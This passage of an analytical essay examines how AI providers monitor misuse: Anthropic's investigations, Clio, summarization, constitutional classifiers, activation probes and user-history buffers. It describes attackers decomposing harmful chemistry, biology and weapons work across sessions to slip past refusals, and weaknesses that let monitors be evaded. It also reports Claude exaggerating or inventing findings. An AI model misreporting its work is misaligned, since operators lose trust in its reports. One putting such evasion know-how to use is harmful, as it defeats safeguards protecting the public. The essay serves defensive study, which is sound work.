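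Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Brown and Bhargav's group write that it did so by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's slightly different account is that the attack's persistence triggered detection, and that investigators then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the organisations affected. At the campaign's peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, several every second, which no person could do by hand.

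The case is less encouraging for people who monitor chemistry and biology questions, because someone who asks seven questions over a term produces no burst of activity. High volume is weak evidence of harm, since honest programmers also run automated agents, but it can give investigators a place to start. In a slow project conducted by chat, they would probably have to start from the content of the questions.

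Anthropic detected the campaign after the successful intrusions but stopped it while it was still active. It then improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection and on new ways to investigate distributed attacks. It also reported that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims. Claude did help the operators, but less than the number of completed jobs would suggest.

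### How Anthropic's investigators search conversations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) names two tools, Clio and hierarchical summarization, that its investigators used alongside the classifiers that check individual requests and answers. The investigators are meant to catch harms that the routine checks miss. Anthropic doesn't say whether these tools were used in the GTG-1002 case.

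Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", groups conversations by topic while trying to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's output, explains the process. A language model first describes some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards those with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another model grades each cluster's summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains details like names to 5 if it contains only general information. The original version also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for browsing.

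An investigator can therefore learn that many users are asking for similar things without reading everybody's conversations. This suits a scheme like the job applications, where many accounts make similar requests, much better than it suits a lone attacker. Because a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, the requests of someone like Livelsberger would either fall into a cluster too small to keep or be grouped with those of many hunters and firework enthusiasts. The rule protects people with unusual interests, including a person planning an unusual crime. Since Anthropic banned accounts in the cases where it used Clio, its investigators must have had some way to get from a general pattern to particular users.

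Hierarchical summarization preserves more of the connection between one user's requests. A model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes those summaries, so an investigator can read a page about an account instead of hundreds of transcripts. If a user asks about ammunition in one conversation, fireworks in another and an anonymous phone in a third, the final summary can mention all three together.

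The weakness is that each round of summarizing loses information. The first round might reduce the question about the phone to "advice on consumer electronics", and the second round could not recover the missing detail. For example, if each round had a 90% chance of preserving a revealing detail, the detail would survive two rounds 81% of the time. A project that depends on five such details would keep all of them only about 35% of the time if the losses were independent.

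Accuracy figures for these tools are easy to misread. A test might show that Clio nearly always assigns conversations to the right topic, but it wouldn't measure Clio's recall or false-positive rate for misuse, because harmful and harmless users can ask about the same topic. An investigator may also read an accurate summary and still be unable to tell whether the user is a novelist or an arsonist. A relevant test would count how many harmful projects investigators find with the tools and how many harmless users' records they open in the process. Anthropic's March 2025 report describes several successful investigations but gives neither number.

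One case in that report shows why investigators want to see several requests together. A user asked Claude to tidy up a data-collection program, improve its interface and write scripts that gathered web addresses. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these techniques have legitimate uses, but together the requests were an attempt to collect leaked passwords and break into people's security cameras.

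Personal details could also survive several of Clio's privacy stages if the stages share a weakness, as *Clio* (2024) acknowledges. If four independent checks each missed one identifying detail in ten, only one in 10,000 would get through, but if all four missed the same details, one in ten would. The paper also warns that a summary could expose a sensitive community without identifying any individual. Its remedies are regular audits and newer models.

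Brown and Bhargav's group consider it too slow and expensive to regroup all past transcripts whenever a new request arrives, because the work grows with the square of the number of transcripts. A tool that sorts conversations in batches can help an investigator find a campaign already under way, but a provider would need a faster tool to block a request before the model answers it.

### Judging the requests in hindsight

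Livelsberger's questions seem to lead directly to the explosion once an investigator knows that he blew up a truck. A monitor would have had to recognise the connection without knowing what he would do. It would also have seen these questions mixed in with anything else he asked, whereas news reports list only the ones related to the explosion.

The police also had an easier task than a provider does, because they started with one man and checked whether his history fitted the crime. A provider has to search every user's history to find out who is planning a crime.

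Livelsberger's history would have been a useful warning only if few harmless users have similar ones, and nobody has published a count. If one in 100,000 of a provider's 1.2 billion users asked about exploding targets, ammunition and the law on fireworks in the same month, an employee reviewing 100 accounts a day would need 120 working days to check all 12,000 of them. If the figure were one in ten million, there would be 120 accounts, which would take little more than a day. A monitor would be nearly useless at the first rate and quite practical at the second, and the records of the explosion can't be used to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

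An incident shows how one harmful user behaved, so it helps estimate only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The false-positive rate depends on how harmless users behave, so it would remain unknown even with many more incidents, though OpenAI could estimate it from its own traffic.

Investigators would also have to choose the pattern before they searched. With 22 queries to work from, they could easily find a combination that almost no other user shares. A rule based on that combination would seem accurate because it would flag Livelsberger and hardly anyone else, but it would probably miss the next attacker.

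### Which incidents become public

The public learns of misuse mainly when it causes visible harm or when a provider detects it and decides to publish. The record therefore omits slow projects that nobody notices and plans that people abandon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, rather than typical ones.

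Published cases can't be used to judge recall, because providers choose which ones to publish. If 1,000 people split harmful projects into separate requests in a year, and a provider published the ten most interesting cases it caught, readers would see ten successful investigations whether the provider had caught 100 of those people or 900.

A larger collection of detected cases would not solve the problem. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A sample this large can show what banned attackers have in common. But it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it probably underrepresents attackers who are good at looking ordinary. A monitor trained on these accounts might become very good at detecting the kinds of attacker that Anthropic already catches, but miss others.

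Some of the newer cases are still better evidence than those from 2025. An Iranian group that Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used free accounts to build spying software aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's plainly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into smaller tasks in later sessions. Because the same people tried both approaches on the same project, the comparison gives some indication of what splitting up the work achieved. Anthropic did not publish the refusal rate for the smaller tasks, which would have made the comparison more useful.

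In another case, a group in Yemen developed software for guided weapons and divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude.

These cases are strong evidence that decomposition happens outside laboratory studies. They also show that most of a known group's accounts can look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers working on military drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary work. A monitor that linked the accounts automatically would have put those eight under suspicion too, but a reviewer would have found nothing in them to justify a ban.

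### The search for a chemistry and biology case

None of the three incidents from 2025 combined chemistry with biology. Livelsberger asked about explosives, firearms, the law and phones. The job scheme involved employment and computers, and GTG-1002 involved hacking, though some of its targets made chemicals. A monitor that looked only for chemistry and biology together would probably have missed all three.

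Apart from 2026 reports of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, the closest published cases are in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five biology cases from that report, including one about venoms and toxins that don't spread from person to person. Toxins belong to both chemistry and biology, so this case could be an example of a dangerous request that combines the two. But Fox Business doesn't say what the researchers asked or whether they spread their questions over several conversations.

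It is also unclear whether the case was misuse in the same sense as the others. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not allege that any of the researchers meant to cause harm, noting that biological capabilities are dual use. If a provider counted these accounts as confirmed harmful users when testing a monitor, it could end up training the monitor to detect advanced biology.

In one of the five cases, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and more dangerous. It later found that the researchers' prompts were passing through an outside service that sent rejected ones to another AI model, whose answers Anthropic could not control. Anthropic could connect the request to the wider activity, but it still did not know what help the researchers had received or what they wanted it for.

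Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, argues in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that access to AI tools with this level of biological ability should instead be limited to trusted researchers. This would reduce the need to infer a stranger's purpose from a list of questions, though somebody would still have to decide whom to trust. It would have made no difference in Las Vegas, where Livelsberger asked about things the public can buy.

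## Classifiers that read a whole conversation

Anthropic's investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign, but a provider that wants to block a dangerous answer has to judge the conversation while the model is still writing. The provider can use a separate classifier, usually a smaller language model trained to read transcripts and score them for harm. Or it can use a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations of the model answering the user, which are the numbers that model computes as it processes text.

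Either method can use everything said so far, so it could in principle distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner better than a monitor that reads only one message. In practice, these classifiers often react to simpler features, such as technical vocabulary or the length of the conversation, and can score well on a badly designed test by doing so.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. On a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, because the classifiers were also language models, which had to read every prompt and answer.

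A probe avoids most of this cost by reusing work that the main model has already done. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe computes

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b,

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A higher z means that the text looks more harmful, and a standard formula converts it to a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

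The probe scores one token at a time, but the activations at each token depend on all the text before it. The probe can therefore score the word "culture" differently in a conversation about opera than in one about bacteria.

### Judging the answer together with the question

The original system used one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. A harmful question scattered through harmless text could get past the first, and the model's answer could then get past the second if its meaning was clear only alongside the question. Cunningham and Wei's group replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the conversation as context.

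Anthropic offered rewards to people who could defeat each system by finding one method that produced detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious weakness if its answers to more than five of the questions had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old pair, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier.

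The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still do this much better by chance about one time in four. Results for two later systems that also judge answers in context make the improvement more believable, though Anthropic changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
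|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier also refused about half as many ordinary queries as the old pair. Before deployment, the researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Context probably explains part of the difference, because a worrying sentence in an answer may look harmless next to the question that prompted it. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers, which may have helped.

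The exchange classifier's main drawback was that it used 50% more compute than the old pair. To solve this, the last system in the table screens everything with a probe and sends only suspicious exchanges to the separate classifier. In a month-long trial that began in December 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system took a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. It flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal, or roughly one in every 110 that the probe had sent to the classifier.

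On recorded attacks, the probe and a small separate classifier together did better than either alone, and better than two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% added computation, compared with 23.7% for the original system. Newer models and faster software account for some of that reduction.

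The fairest baseline for the new refusal rate is 0.073%, not 0.38%, because the higher figure came from an earlier version and only 5,000 conversations. The final system uses much less compute and is apparently harder to defeat, but it refuses only about a third fewer ordinary queries than that baseline, and more than the system that used two exchange classifiers.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is low enough for blocking answers but far too high for accusing people. If errors were independent, a harmless user who sent 1,000 queries in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Errors probably aren't independent, however. Cunningham and Wei's group found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If every refusal fell on the 1% of queries that concerned advanced chemistry and biology, the system would refuse one in twenty of those.

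### Why technical words set off a probe

The probe's sensitivity to scientific language seems to come partly from its training. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same ten innocent sentences. If training gave every token equal weight, the probe would learn to score those sentences as 50% likely to be harmful.

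Cunningham and Wei's group avoided this by giving most of the weight to the passages the probe already scored highest. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens and weighted each window by the exponential of its average. The probe could then give the shared opening a low score and give high scores only when harmful material appeared.

However, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that a few high-scoring tokens can now decide the outcome. The names of pathogens and toxins appear often in harmful exchanges, so a probe can reduce its training errors by scoring those names highly. But microbiologists and students use the same names, which leads to false alarms. These persisted even though the earlier training data included many harmless scientific exchanges, so He, Sel and colleagues changed the training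 rule.

In one of their examples, a science-fiction writer wants believable names for invented diseases and suggests a variation on "Ebola". The older probe flagged the conversation because the alarming word outweighed the writer's plain explanation of what the names were for.

### Requiring more than one strong signal

He and Sel's group kept the 16-token windows. If z̄ₜ is the average score of the window ending at token t, then

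z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

During training, their method takes the K highest window averages in the exchange and averages those:

exchange score = (sum of the K highest values of z̄ₜ) / K.

They used K = 8, so a harmful label now requires eight high-scoring windows, and a harmless label requires the eight highest-scoring windows to have a low average score.

For example, suppose a novelist's conversation has 100 windows, of which four score 6 and the rest score −2. In a harmful conversation of the same length, 16 windows score 3 and the rest score −2. Weighting by exponentials gives the novelist's four high windows more than 99% of the weight, so the averages are about 5.9 for the novelist's conversation and 2.8 for the harmful one. With K = 8, the harmful conversation correctly scores higher, with 3 compared to (4 × 6 − 4 × 2) / 8 = 2 for the novelist's.

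The second change is a penalty for uneven scores, which discourages isolated peaks. It applies only to the harmless training examples. A harmful exchange may contain a dangerous request near the beginning and a follow-up much later, with harmless text between them, so penalizing its uneven scores would suppress real evidence. Applying the penalty to every example gave slightly worse results in the chemistry tests.

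The method may require less evidence than this description suggests, because the windows overlap. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, roughly a long sentence. One extreme token also raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it, so requiring eight high windows does not by itself prevent a single token from triggering detection. The benefit presumably comes from what the probe learns under the new rule, rather than from filtering out single words. Raising K to 16 made the results worse.

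Once in use, the probe keeps a running average in which each new score counts for 10%. After 50 tokens, a score contributes about 0.5% as much as it did at first. The probe can still use earlier parts of the conversation through the model's activations, but it doesn't accumulate a record of suspicious moments.

### What the new rule improved

He and Sel's group tested probes on three freely available models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One biology test set combined about 7,000 harmful exchanges, collected from people attacking Anthropic's safeguards, with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat. Another contained only biology conversations, some of which violated policy. For chemistry, they compared 895 harmful requests with 3,127 harmless items, including exam questions and chemistry questions from WildChat users.

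At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new method raised recall on the biology tests by 35.55% over the older probe. This seems to mean percentage points, since the paper expresses its other gains that way. The whole improvement appears as extra recall because the false-positive rate was fixed, but a provider could choose a higher threshold to get fewer false alarms and a smaller gain in recall.

The AUC rose much less, from 97.40% to 98.21% on Llama 3.1, because it was already close to its limit. He and Sel's group therefore also report what amounts to average recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with the range below 1% counting as much as the range above it. Random guessing would score about 2%. On the biology tests, the older probe scored 65% and the new method scored 82%. Most of the gain comes from replacing exponential weighting with the top eight windows, and the penalty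 for uneven scores adds about three points.

The choice of harmless conversations affected the results even more. Another probe in the study, which relies on the single highest-scoring window, had an average recall of 93% when the harmless conversations came from general chat. Its recall fell to 20% when the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology. In the general test, this probe could do well largely by recognising biology. The new method's recall fell from 96% to 68%, which is much better than 20% but would still leave many harmful conversations undetected.

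The chemistry tests show the same thing. The figures below are average recall for probes on Llama 3.1, and every row uses the same harmful requests.

| Harmless material in the test | Older probe | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chat users' questions on other subjects | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| Chat users' questions about chemistry | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The new method raises the score by about four points when tested on real chemistry questions, but replacing those with questions on other subjects raises it by almost twenty. Exam questions are the easiest, even though many are about chemistry, probably because they look nothing like a request for help. A developer who tested only on exam questions could wrongly conclude that the problem of false alarms was solved.

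He and Sel's group also wrote 448 harmless prompts that used 64 alarming biological terms in crossword clues, translations, spelling corrections and similar settings. Every probe did worse on these prompts, as did a separately trained classifier, which suggests that reliance on keywords isn't limited to probes. The new method beat the older probe by 1.5 points of AUC on one model and 2.7 on another.

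Most of the probes still wrongly flagged people asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. The new method also did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. These conversations can produce the steady run of high scores that the new rule treats as evidence of harm, so working scientists are still the people most likely to be wrongly flagged.

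### When a classifier counts turns

Besides vocabulary, a classifier can learn to use length as a shortcut if the harmful and harmless conversations in a test differ in length. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, shows how a classifier can get nearly perfect results from little more than length.

In one study, researchers had one AI model try, step by step, to lead another into answering a forbidden request, and collected 7,525 of these attacks. They represented each message as a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, so that a conversation became a path. Simple classifiers then used features of the path, such as its length and average speed, to predict whether the attack had succeeded, with an AUC of 0.991.

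But attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight. The number of turns was therefore almost enough to tell whether an attack had succeeded. Removing the turn count from the data made no real difference, because a path gets longer with every turn, so its length could be used instead.

Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of the 2,926 attacks that had lasted at least that long. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, which is better than chance but weak. Of the attacks that the best version of the classifier flagged, 32% had succeeded, compared with 22% of all the attacks in this test.

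They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. An AUC can be converted into a distance d between two groups:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. An AUC of 0.991 gives a distance of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. If both kinds of feature follow bell curves and are independent within each group, their squared distances add up. Length then accounts for 1 − 0.74² / 3.35², or about 95%, of the squared total.

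Every conversation in this study was an attack, so the results don't measure how often such a classifier would flag harmless users. The classifier's score was also inflated because it learned to use the point at which the experimenters stopped each conversation, information a live monitor wouldn't have. At the third turn, there is no way to tell whether the conversation will end there or continue to the eighth.

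The same mistake can occur in tests with harmless users. If every harmful conversation in a test has ten turns and every harmless one has two, a program that only counts turns would get a perfect AUC. In real use, it would flag students working through long problems and miss anyone who got a dangerous answer quickly.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme version of this. The detector calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to start its reply with "Sure", then compares that change with the one that known unsafe prompts produce. It was tested on 537 attacks written by people. Against 183 harmless conversations written by an AI model, mostly two turns long and on subjects like cooking and travel, the AUC was 0.98. Against 2,000 real WildChat conversations of similar length to the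 attacks, it was 0.76.

The threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones. Sheta and Deuja's group changed both the length and the content of the harmless conversations, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Still, it suggests that developers should set thresholds on real conversations. Cunningham and Wei's group used WildChat to set the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers for a 0.1% refusal rate, and the classifiers refused a smaller share of the company's own traffic.

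### When more context helps

Pramod and colleagues' monitors caught more harmful transcripts when they could read the conversation so far. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, also found that their detector classified more conversations correctly when it read all the user's messages so far than when it read only the current one. They tested it both ways on the same 896 conversations.

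About half of the harmless conversations contained harmful or toxic words, and context should help most with these. However, this measure counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that context reduced false alarms. Qiu and Li had also set the detector's threshold on complete prompts, which an accumulated history resembles more closely than a single message does. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the detector text more like the prompts used to set its threshold.

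Sheta and Deuja's group found the opposite for their detector. On real conversations it worked best when it scored each user message separately, and it got worse as they added more of the history. They think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. On a second model, reading the full history worked best, but the detector barely beat chance there.

A detector can avoid some of this dilution by keeping the messages distinct. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that summarises each turn separately, looks at how the turns relate and returns to the details when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it had half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested. So how a detector combines messages seems to matter at least as much as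 how many it reads.

### Testing a mixture of subjects

None of these studies measures whether combining chemistry with biology is itself a sign of misuse. He and Sel's group come closest, but they trained and tested their biology and chemistry probes separately. Some of the conversations may well have included both subjects, but the researchers didn't compare those with conversations about only one.

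A developer who finds that a classifier gives higher scores to conversations that mix sciences might wrongly conclude that it has learned something about dangerous combinations. A conversation that covers two sciences will often be longer than one that covers a single science, and will probably contain more technical terms, such as names of toxins. Either difference could raise the score.

A useful test would include four groups of real or realistic conversations: harmful and harmless ones about one science, and harmful and harmless ones that mix two. Researchers would match the groups for length, technical vocabulary and level of expertise. They could then measure how much mixing sciences raises the classifier's score in harmful conversations and in harmless ones. If it raised both equally, it would add false alarms without helping to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

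Existing results give some reason to expect the mixture to add little. Context helped the science-fiction writer because it showed what she wanted the names for. A count of the subjects in her conversation would have shown only that she had mentioned diseases. For a toxicologist, the count would probably add to the false alarms that her vocabulary already causes.

A conversation's subject can still help a provider decide what to read closely. Cunningham and Wei's group note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier to identify content about biology and send it to a second classifier that uses more compute. It is fine for the first classifier to flag many harmless scientists, because the second checks whether what they wrote is harmful.

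## Scoring a user's whole history

A classifier that reads one conversation has no information about the ones before it. Brown and Sabbaghi's group tested whether a provider does better by judging each user on the requests from all their conversations combined. Their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) consist of a method for generating test questions and two sets of questions made with it, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. In this test, the provider tries to flag a harmful user before they complete a harmful task, but doesn't need to identify which request was dangerous.

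### Fifty questions that models refuse

The researchers needed questions on which help from a strong, safeguarded model would matter. Uplift is the difference between two success rates, so a question is useless for measuring it if a weak model without safeguards can already find the answer. A question that the safeguarded model answers when asked directly is also unsuitable, because nobody would have a reason to split it up.

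Brown and Sabbaghi's group started from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Leading models almost never refuse these questions, so the group had GPT-4.1 write harder and more harmful ones based on them. The group kept only questions that had a correct answer, that safety-trained models refused, and that the weak model answered no better than chance.

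In biology, GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidate questions over three rounds. The second round focused on dangerous topics that the first had missed. Of these candidates, 57 passed, and the researchers removed the seven most like the others. The cybersecurity set has 15 questions. Difficult mathematics problems and the usual lists of forbidden requests yielded no suitable questions, because none were both hard enough and consistently refused.

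On the remaining questions, decomposition gave the weak model substantial uplift in biology and less in cybersecurity, where models already refused fewer requests.

The size of the uplift depends heavily on which weak model the attacker has. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger free model, scored 68% on the biology questions without help and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, though it gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, partly because it had refused many of the questions when asked directly. Free models have improved a lot since then, so an attacker with a current one would probably gain less on these fifty questions.

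### How much one request reveals

For the detection tests, the researchers split both kinds of question into fragments. Fragments of the refused BSD questions counted as harmful, and fragments of WMDP questions counted as harmless.

Training Llama Guard 3 on a fifth of the examples raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.76 for single fragments and from 0.71 to 0.89 for jailbreaks, but the fragments remained much harder to recognise.

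These conditions favoured the provider. The same small model had written all the attacks, so the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. There were also only fifty harmful questions. If fragments of one question appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have done well by recognising a topic from its training. It would probably score below 0.76 against an unfamiliar attacker.

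### A buffer of suspicious requests

The simplest way to judge a user is to give a language model that person's most recent requests. Brown and Sabbaghi's group assumed that the model could read about 30 at a time. This worked when half of a harmful user's requests were harmful, but not when they were scattered among many harmless ones, because the model no longer saw the older requests as new ones came in. This can happen unintentionally, since someone who also uses a chatbot for emails and recipes could easily send 30 harmless requests between two harmful ones.

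Their alternative is a user-level buffer, which keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the newest:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each request on its own.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
3. A second model, the judge, reads these requests in order from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or harmless.
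4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

The researchers tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Livelsberger's 22 queries before the Las Vegas explosion would all have fitted in the buffer, as long as he asked about little else.

| Judge | AUC on single requests | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
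| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but gained far more from the buffer. This suggests that a judge needs some general reasoning ability to use a history, though two models are too few to be sure. Both models are old, and a current one might well do better.

The buffer also takes little compute to run. A new request changes it only if its score is higher than one of the 30 already there. If scores arrive in random order, this happens about 107 times in a history of 400 requests, so the judge could skip nearly three-quarters of the requests. The buffer also needs only modest storage, up to 30 messages per user, or 36 billion for a provider with 1.2 billion users.

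The loss of privacy seems to me larger than the amount of data stored suggests, because the buffer holds the most alarming questions each person has ever asked. For most people these would be about illness, drugs, crime or a frightening news story.

An AUC of 0.86 still falls well short of what a provider needs. If the scores of harmful and harmless users both follow bell curves, a monitor with this AUC would have to flag about 40% of harmless users to catch 90% of harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch about 21% of harmful users. At that rate, in the earlier illustration of a million accounts that ask advanced questions in one sensitive field, it would flag about 10,000 harmless users and 105 of the 500 harmful ones, a precision of 1%.

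The test also judged each simulated history only once. A live monitor would judge a user again whenever the buffer changed, and one wrong verdict would cut the user off. Successive verdicts would be strongly correlated, because most of the 30 requests stay the same, but the share of harmless users flagged at some point would still be higher than the share flagged in a single check.

### Diluting a history with harmless requests

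Precision falls as harmless requests make up more of a history. For single requests, this is just the base-rate problem. The figures below show precision at a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of a harmful user's requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
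| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | less than 0.1% | 17.4% |

If these shares are the base rates for single requests, Bayes' theorem gives a false-positive rate of roughly 55% to 60% in each of the first three rows. The classifier is about equally good in all three, but it has fewer harmful requests to find. Brown and Sabbaghi's group also lists "false-positive rates" beside these figures, but each is exactly one minus the precision, which is the share of flags that were wrong.

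The buffer's precision hardly changes, which the researchers count in its favour. But the two columns aren't directly comparable if one counts requests and the other counts users. The last row is also doubtful evidence of detection. If one request in 4,000 is harmful, a history of 400 requests has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. Unless the histories behind this row were much longer, most of the "harmful" users had sent nothing harmful, and no monitor could have recognised them. The steady precision may mostly reflect how many harmful users the test contained.

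Suppose scores follow bell curves and the classifier has an AUC of 0.76, which puts the average harmful request one standard deviation above the average harmless one. If 40 of a user's 400 requests are harmful, the buffer will hold about 11 of them, compared with three in a random set of 30. But if only four are harmful, the buffer will hold one or two of them on average, with only about a 1% chance of holding all four.

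Long histories can also make harmless users look dangerous. Under the same assumptions, if a harmless user has sent 400 requests, the 30 most suspicious average 1.9 standard deviations above the norm. If another user has sent only 30 requests, all of them harmful, those average 1.0. The harmless user's buffer therefore looks more suspicious, unless the judge accounts for the length of the history. A provider could correct for this by comparing users only with others who have sent a similar number of requests.

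### Who counted as harmless

The harmless users in this test were unusual. Their requests were fragments of WMDP questions, so they asked only about hazardous biology or related subjects. This makes the test hard, because a monitor can't succeed by recognising biology, as one of the probes in He and Sel's experiments largely did. It also makes the test useful, because a provider faces a similar problem when it has to tell a virologist from someone planning an attack.

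The test does not use a sample of real users, however. Most people's 30 most suspicious requests would look far milder than those in the test, so a monitor might clear them more easily. But the test includes no novelists, worried parents or players of *Plague Inc.*, so it can't measure how often the judge would flag them.

The harmful and harmless fragments also differed in ways unrelated to harm. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions behind the harmful fragments, and the filters selected the difficult ones. A classifier could therefore raise its score by detecting harder questions or GPT-4.1's style. A fairer comparison would use harmless questions that GPT-4.1 wrote on the same topics and at the same difficulty.

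### Whether the judge notices a combination

The buffer selects requests by how suspicious each one looks alone, so it doesn't directly measure how dangerous they are together. If a project needs one alarming question and four ordinary ones about equipment and supplies, the buffer may never include the ordinary ones.

The improvement in AUC doesn't show that the judge detected combinations either. Averaging several weak scores gives a more reliable score, whatever the requests are about. If a user's requests were all harmful and the errors were independent, averaging Llama 3's scores over just four of them would raise its AUC from 0.71 to about 0.87, which is as large as the whole gain from the buffer. Many of the simulated histories included harmless requests, so averaging alone would have done worse on those, but a judge could still achieve much of the improvement by counting suspicious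 requests.

The simulated users' histories may not have contained much evidence of a single project. A 400-request history in which half the requests are harmful contains 200 harmful fragments, and a single question usually yields about a dozen at most, so the history probably draws on many of the fifty questions. It looks more like the work of someone with a broad interest in forbidden topics than someone working towards one goal.

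Researchers could check this by running the judge on two groups of harmful users whose suspicious requests have the same individual scores. Each user's suspicious requests would all come from a single project in the first group and from many unrelated projects in the second. If the judge flagged both groups equally often, it would be responding to the number of suspicious requests rather than to how they fit together.

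A similar comparison of histories that do and don't mix chemistry with biology could test the cross-topic signal. Brown and Sabbaghi's group ran neither comparison. They have no chemistry set, although WMDP includes chemistry questions, and they didn't measure whether a mixture of subjects made a user easier to identify. Their results support looking at a user's history but give no reason to treat chemistry and biology together as a warning sign.

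### Later tests of memory across conversations

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the buffer experiment. The code is public under the paper's earlier title, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, but researchers must apply for access to the questions. Restricting access is sensible because the questions were chosen for being harmful, but it makes the results harder to check.

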